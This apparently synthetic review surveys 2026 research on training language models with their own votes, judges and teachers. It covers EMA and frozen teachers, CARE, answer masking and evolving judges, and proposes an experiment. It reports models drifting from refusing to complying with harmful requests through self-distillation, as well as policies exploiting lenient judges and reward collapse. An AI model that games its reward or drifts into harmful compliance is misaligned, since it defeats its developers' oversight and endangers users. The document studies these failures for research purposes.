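A model can also start out safe and become unsafe by teaching itself. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on their own responses to 20 harmful requests. Both models initially refused or gave safe answers. The teacher was the current model with a short, harmless addition to the prompt, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls". The student learned to respond as the teacher did, but without the addition in its prompt, and became the next teacher.

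On a separate test with 440 unsafe questions, Qwen3's compliance rose from 31 to 97 per cent and Phi-4's from 26 to 94 per cent when they trained on the teacher's responses with "Excellent" in the prompt. When they trained on the student's own responses, compliance reached between 47 and 57 per cent. These figures come from the training epoch with the worst safety scores, so they are peaks rather than typical results. An instruction not to help with the request did not make the models less safe, so repeated self-training alone did not cause the rise in compliance.

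Similar failures occurred when a simulated user praised the model's refusals, and when the researchers trained the model on harmless prompts they had chosen for their expected effect on safety. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not cause these failures. The problem was worse in larger models.

In this experiment, an old checkpoint should be the better teacher. Each teacher was the latest student, which corresponds to a decay of 0. At the start, the harmless additions either lowered the model's compliance or left it about the same, so a teacher frozen at that point would have continued to provide mostly safe targets. An EMA teacher would probably have slowed the decline. These are predictions, but they follow from how each teacher inherited its student's changes.

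The main reply to the lock-in argument is that inertia can also protect good values. As Guo and colleagues note, an EMA limits how much a single bad update can contaminate the teacher, although contamination can still build up over a long run. A developer who has tested an early checkpoint and found its values sound may want the same inertia that would be harmful in a biased model. The frozen teacher's success in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* is an example of inertia being useful.

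But a teacher that changes during training can sometimes teach a norm better than a fixed one. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to complete tasks while withholding personal information the situation did not call for. Training deteriorated within a few epochs when the current student was the teacher, while a fixed teacher became outdated. An EMA teacher gave the best balance between privacy and task completion. The starting model presumably still had something to learn about privacy, so keeping its original judgments was not enough.

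### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have directly tested whether an EMA teacher locks in an early value. The comparisons of frozen and EMA teachers on safety and privacy measured which teacher produced the better model, but did not plant a bias at the start and measure how long it survived a correction.

The closest result is a side experiment by Liu and colleagues. They took models whose last stage of training had reversed an earlier political preference and scaled down that stage's weight changes, which amounts to averaging the weights from before and after the reversal. In models with two stages of training, this switched 59 per cent of the affected answers back from Democratic to Republican majority opinions, and 48 per cent back in the other direction. When the last stage had kept the original preference, the same operation switched at most 1 per cent. Weight averaging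 can therefore undo a recent change in values. But the experiment averaged the weights only once, after training had ended, so it doesn't show what happens when the averaged model then teaches the student.

Their eleven starting models would suit a direct test. Researchers could correct each one through supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers, a method known to work without a teacher, while also training it to match a teacher's answers to the same questions. The teacher would be frozen in some runs and an EMA with a decay of 0.99 or 0.999 in others. A second set of runs would start from a neutral model and briefly introduce one-sided answers midway through training.

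If the two equations are roughly right, the slower EMA teacher should preserve most of the initial preference for thousands of steps and suppress most of the temporary one. The frozen teacher should look almost the same as the slower EMA teacher for the first few hundred steps, so the runs would have to last several thousand steps to tell a delayed correction from a permanent bias.

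## What else does a time-averaged signal need before it can be trusted?

Averaging recombines judgments a model has already made, so it can't expose an error that every version of the model shares. Something else has to supply the missing information, or at least keep the error from compounding. Researchers tried several ways of doing this in 2026, but none of them averaged the judge over time, so it is unknown how well they would combine with averaging.

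### Buying true labels where the vote does most harm

An outside label is most useful where it changes training most. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, measure that change as the distance between two sets of advantages,

$$d = \lVert A - \tilde A\rVert,$$

where $A$ comes from the true answer and $\tilde A$ from the majority vote. In the invented example about the divisors of 360, six answers were 12 and four were 24. The true label reverses every advantage there, so $d$ is 6.3, the largest possible value for ten answers. If only one answer had been 24, alongside six answers of 12 and three other wrong ones, $d$ would be 5.3. With no 24 at all, the true label would make every reward zero and $d$ would be 3.2. The label would then prevent harm but teach nothing.

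The measure therefore favours questions that the model sometimes solves but where its majority vote is wrong. Computing it requires the true answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, estimates it with two small networks. Their inputs are the model's internal state, the lengths of its answers and the spread of its votes. One network estimates whether the majority is right. The quarter of questions with the most reliable votes (a tenth for the smallest Qwen model) keep their pseudo-labels, with the advantages scaled down by the estimated chance of error. The other network estimates $d$ for the remaining questions. CARE obtains true labels where this estimate is highest, for up to 20 per cent of all questions, and discards the rest. More than half of the questions have no influence on the update.

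The table shows average accuracy in per cent on six sets of mathematics problems, for Qwen3 models of three sizes trained on DAPO.

| Labels | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.89 | 14.72 | 25.39 |
| Majority votes only | 23.18 | 32.03 | 36.52 |
| True labels for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.86 | 32.15 | 35.46 |
| CARE, with 20% true labels | 25.67 | 37.07 | 43.59 |
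| True labels for all | 26.69 | 41.14 | 44.59 |

Buying labels at random achieved nothing, because the wrong votes on the other questions still led to collapse. Random buying worked better when the researchers left the other questions out. Part of CARE's gain must therefore come from discarding doubtful votes, which requires no purchased labels. A developer with a time-averaged judge could also discard doubtful votes.

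CARE adds a fully external signal, since the labels it obtains come from an answer key. For a preference such as flattery, the labels would have to be people's considered judgments. The two networks would also have to use those judgments to learn where the model's own verdicts are wrong, and nobody has tested whether they can.

### Masking the answer

*Don't Peek at the Answer*, which reported the model that answered 1 to nearly every problem, proposes a remedy that needs no labels. The model's answers still determine the rewards, but the update is computed only on the tokens of the reasoning before the final answer. The model can then no longer raise its reward directly by making "1" more likely as an answer.

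The reward for an answer is the share of answers in the group that match it. When the group has only two distinct answers, dividing by the standard deviation makes this reward equivalent to a majority vote. Masking changes where the error can affect training but does not correct it. In the example, training would still favour the reasoning that leads to 12.

That was enough to prevent collapse in runs of ten passes through the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Removing the mask brought the collapse back. Letting a quarter of the usual update through to the answer tokens was still safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three quarters to a rapid collapse. A stronger starting model didn't solve the problem. With Qwen3-14B-Base, accuracy under majority voting rose from 76.31 to 79.77 per cent and then fell to 75.09. With masking, it peaked at 80.58 and ended at 80.25.

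The paper's proof doesn't fully establish that masking prevents collapse. It shows that the rewards no longer act directly on the answer tokens, and that collapsing the reasoning instead would incur a penalty that grows with its length, but not that this penalty always exceeds the reward. The reasoning and the answer also share weights, so an update to one can still change the other.

Masking only changes the loop. It suits problems with a short final answer, where a shared habit can be confined to a few tokens. A judge's leniency or taste for flattery isn't confined that way, and the reasoning could still become more lenient if the verdict were masked.

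The same paper tested three ready-made reward models that score reasoning step by step. Runs with each one collapsed within about 40 training steps, and in two cases accuracy fell from around 53 per cent to zero. So a separate model does not necessarily provide a useful outside signal.

### Checking what is easier to check than to solve

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 22 from 3, 5 and 7. Finding 3 × 5 + 7 takes some searching, while checking it takes two operations.

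He and colleagues used this asymmetry to train Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 4,000 Countdown problems. Each model wrote a solution, then reread it under a checking prompt and judged it correct or incorrect. That verdict became the reward. For comparison, they also trained the same models with a reward for confidence and with true rewards from a program. Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with the confidence reward.

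The verdicts grew less accurate until around step 200, as the policy began to exploit the checker. They then recovered and stayed right more than half the time, while the true reward kept rising. The recovery is encouraging, although that level of accuracy is a low standard for a yes-or-no verdict. The checker also had to be able to follow its prompt. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved with only one of two checking prompts, whereas the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60 to over 80 per cent.

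He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, because the rules of arithmetic determine whether a solution is right. But the model applies those rules itself, so the signal is only partly external. It would be fully external if a program evaluated the expression. Unlike voting, self-verification can catch a wrong solution that the model is confident in, because adding up the numbers can show that they miss the target. Rentschler and Roberts also had a model judge its own answers to school mathematics problems, and accuracy eventually collapsed. A chain of reasoning is harder to check than a sum, and judging whether advice is honest may be no easier than giving honest advice.

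### Judges that learn alongside the student

If a frozen judge limits what the student can learn, the judge could be trained too. *RECURSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge that reads an answer, explains its reasoning and decides whether the answer meets each criterion in a rubric. A checker, a copy of the judge renewed at every step, then scores the explanation from 0 to 4. This score is the judge's only reward.

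The form of the checker's output affected whether training improved accuracy. When the checker also answered yes or no to each criterion, training made "yes" more common in both roles, and the reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 while accuracy stayed at 0.73. When the checker gave a numerical score instead, accuracy rose from 0.724 to 0.787 along with the reward.

The researchers then compared different checkers for a Qwen3.5 judge with 9 billion parameters. Each cell below shows the best checkpoint's result before the arrow and the last checkpoint's result after it. The first two columns give accuracy in per cent, and the third gives the correlation with human ratings.

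| Checker | Hard criteria | Medical answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (judge before training) | 60.8 | 82.5 | 0.422 |
| Current judge | 73.7 → 75.9 | 85.9 → 82.9 | 0.441 → 0.345 |
| Starting judge, frozen | 62.7 → 61.3 | 85.0 → 76.0 | 0.442 → 0.454 |
| Larger model, frozen | 73.1 → 72.4 | 79.8 → 79.7 | 0.471 → 0.459 |

The new judge learned little about the hard criteria from the frozen starting judge. Freezing avoided the late decline on summaries but allowed a worse one on medical answers, so it was not safer on every task. Liu and colleagues conclude that the judge and checker need to develop together. That conclusion is too strong, because the larger frozen checker nearly matched the current judge on the hard criteria and did better on summaries, though its medical results fell below the starting level.

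The late decline resembles the growing leniency that was only hypothetical in earlier sections. Between steps 160 and 200, the checker increasingly gave mediocre explanations scores of 3 or 4. An older or averaged checker might have been less lenient, but the experiment included only the two extremes, decays of 0 and 1.

People entered the process through 100 prompts with verified labels, which decided when to stop. The stopping measure was

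$$V = \frac{A + 2(1-e)}{3},$$

where $A$ is the judge's accuracy on those prompts and $e$ the checker's average error as a fraction of the scale. It peaked at 0.742 at step 130, and the paper's figures imply about 0.70 at step 200. That fall lies within the 95 per cent interval around the peak (0.685 to 0.797), so 100 prompts give only a rough warning. But accuracy on the full set of criteria also fell, from 95.3 to 89.7 per cent. On the hard criteria alone, accuracy kept rising, and a developer watching only that number would have stopped too late. RECURSE therefore changes the loop that produces the rewards and uses an outside signal only to choose the checkpoint.

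*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains the judge on comparisons instead. One model writes difficult tasks, another solves them, and a reward model, the judge, scores the solutions. The judge's training labels are based on how each answer was produced. The solver's answer counts as better than the task writer's, because only the solver has been trained to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

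These assumptions can fail. When Claude Opus 4.8 independently compared the answers, it preferred the solver's to the task writer's in 87.9 per cent of first-round cases and about 66 per cent of later ones. It preferred the assembled answers in only 21.1 per cent of first-round cases, but in 70 to 80 per cent towards the end. The two kinds of pairs were equally common, so nearly half of the first round's labels were wrong by Claude's judgment.

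The judge's accuracy on an independent test still rose from 92.61 to 93.95 per cent over ten rounds, with the largest gain on pairs in which the better answer was written more plainly. With a 4-billion-weight solver, average scores on tasks with checkable answers were 44.91 before training, 52.72 with a frozen judge and 54.38 with the learning judge. On open-ended tasks scored by other language models, the corresponding scores were 9.58, 16.37 and 20.81. Most of the improvement thus occurred even with a frozen judge, although scores with that judge levelled off after about three rounds.

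J-Zero also mainly changes the loop. Its name refers to training without external data, but outside information entered through the judge, which began as a published reward model already trained on curated preferences. The comparisons between solver and task writer have another weakness, because the solver is trained to score well with the judge. If it learns that the judge overrates flattery, its answers will contain more flattery than the task writer's, and labelling them as better would strengthen the judge's mistake.

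In both experiments, a judge that kept learning outperformed a frozen starting judge at its best checkpoint. But the runs were short, at 200 steps for RECURSE and 150 solver steps for J-Zero. In the comparisons of frozen and EMA teachers, updated teachers also tended to win short runs, but some lost longer ones.

### What the methods cost

An EMA teacher needs one extra set of weights and usually has to generate its own answers. A checkpoint ensemble needs $K$ sets of weights, and scoring each finished answer takes $K$ forward passes (complete runs through a network). The table compares published methods, leaving out any reference model used only to limit how far the policy moves.

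| Method | Extra full models | Generated per question | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TTRL* | none | 64 answers | none |
| Co-rewarding-II | EMA teacher | 8 student and 8 teacher answers | none |
| *M-GRPO* | EMA teacher | 24 student and 8 teacher answers | none |
| Li and colleagues' checkpoint vote | 7 checkpoints | 64 answers, 8 per checkpoint | none |
| Wang and colleagues' CARE | none | 8 answers | 20% of questions |
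| *Don't Peek at the Answer* | none | 8 full and 56 short answers | none |
| Liu and colleagues' RECURSE | copy of the judge | 8 judgments and 8 checks | 100 prompts, for stopping |
| Chu and colleagues' J-Zero | task writer and judge | 5 solver answers | none during training |

Li and colleagues used their vote for testing, not for training. Their figures show that an ensemble voting on short answers can divide a fixed number of attempts among its members. Dividing the attempts this way adds little computation beyond loading the other models. At two bytes per weight, five checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model take up 80 gigabytes, compared with 32 for a student and an EMA teacher.

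In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, a masked training step for a 1.7-billion-weight model on eight GPUs took 54 seconds with eight answers per question, 77 with sixteen and 272 with 64. Based on these timings, an EMA teacher that generates eight answers of its own would lengthen each step by up to about 40 per cent, probably less because the student doesn't train on the teacher's answers. With five checkpoints generating eight answers each, a step would take up to roughly 175 seconds, a little over three times as long as with the student alone.

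The extra answers barely changed the average score there, which was 34.38 with eight answers, 34.66 with sixteen and 34.42 with 64. The 56 short answers in the table raised it to 35.19 in about the time needed for sixteen full answers. To produce each short answer, the model reads two of its eight solutions and states which final answer they support.

Human labelling is the most demanding part of CARE. The method took only 8 per cent more computing time than training on randomly chosen labels, but labelling 20 per cent of the 17,398 DAPO questions requires about 3,500 labels per pass. If each took an expert ten minutes, that would be 580 hours. Checking RECURSE's 100 prompts at the same rate would take about 17 hours. A developer who can get only a few labels may do better to use them to decide when to stop training, since true labels for a random fifth of the questions did not prevent collapse.

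### A proposed test

The following experiment is a proposal. No published study appears to have compared all these judges under equal conditions. A language model would train on answers to open-ended questions, with grades from one of five kinds of judge:

| Judge | Source of its five grades per answer |
|---|---|
| Current student | five samples from the current weights |
| Frozen | five samples from the starting model |
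| EMA, decay 0.999 | five samples from the averaged weights |
| Checkpoint ensemble | one sample from each of the last five checkpoints, saved 200 steps apart |
| Independent | one sample from each of five separately pretrained models, frozen |

Every answer gets five grades, so the conditions differ only in where the grades come from. Otherwise, an ensemble could do better merely by sampling more often. Training the independent judges takes extra computing, so the other conditions should receive as many additional grades as that computing could produce.

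Each run would last 3,000 steps. In one set of runs, the starting model would already overrate flattering answers slightly. In a second set, the student would train on grades that overrate answers expressing great certainty for 100 steps, starting at step 1,500. A third set would have no planted bias. In the runs with early bias, each independent judge should have a different bias of equal strength, so that the independent judges don't do better simply because they started without bias. People would grade 2 per cent of the training questions in every run, to provide a weak correction whose progress the researchers can follow.

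Running each combination three times requires 45 runs. At 54 seconds per step, they would take about 85 days on one eight-GPU machine, not counting grading.

The trusted set would contain 1,000 pairs of answers, each compared by several people, and would not be used for training, tuning or deciding when to stop. With that many pairs, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points. People should also grade fresh answers from the policy every 500 steps, to catch the policy exploiting the judge.

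The researchers would measure:

- the judge's accuracy on the trusted set and the fresh answers;
- the difference between the reward the policy receives and the grade people give it;
- the strength of each planted bias in the judge and the policy, using pairs of answers that differ only in flattery or expressed certainty;
- the correlation between the errors of the judges in each ensemble.

The correlation between the judges' errors would show early on whether averaging can reduce error much. Averaging five judges leaves 36 per cent of the variance in their errors if the correlation is 0.2, but 84 per cent if it is 0.8. The late bias would test how long the protection lasts. By about step 2,400, all five checkpoints in the ensemble would date from after the biased grades, so any protection from older versions would be gone.

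The results would support averaging if the EMA judge or the checkpoint ensemble ended with higher grades from people than both the current and the frozen judge, without preserving the early bias much longer than the current judge does. The clearest evidence against averaging would be a final score no better than the frozen judge's and an early bias that lasts longer than it does under the current judge. If five samples from the current student did as well as five checkpoints, the benefit would come from repeated sampling rather than from averaging over time. If the independent judges did much better with the same amount of computing, developers would have little reason to use it on older versions of one model.
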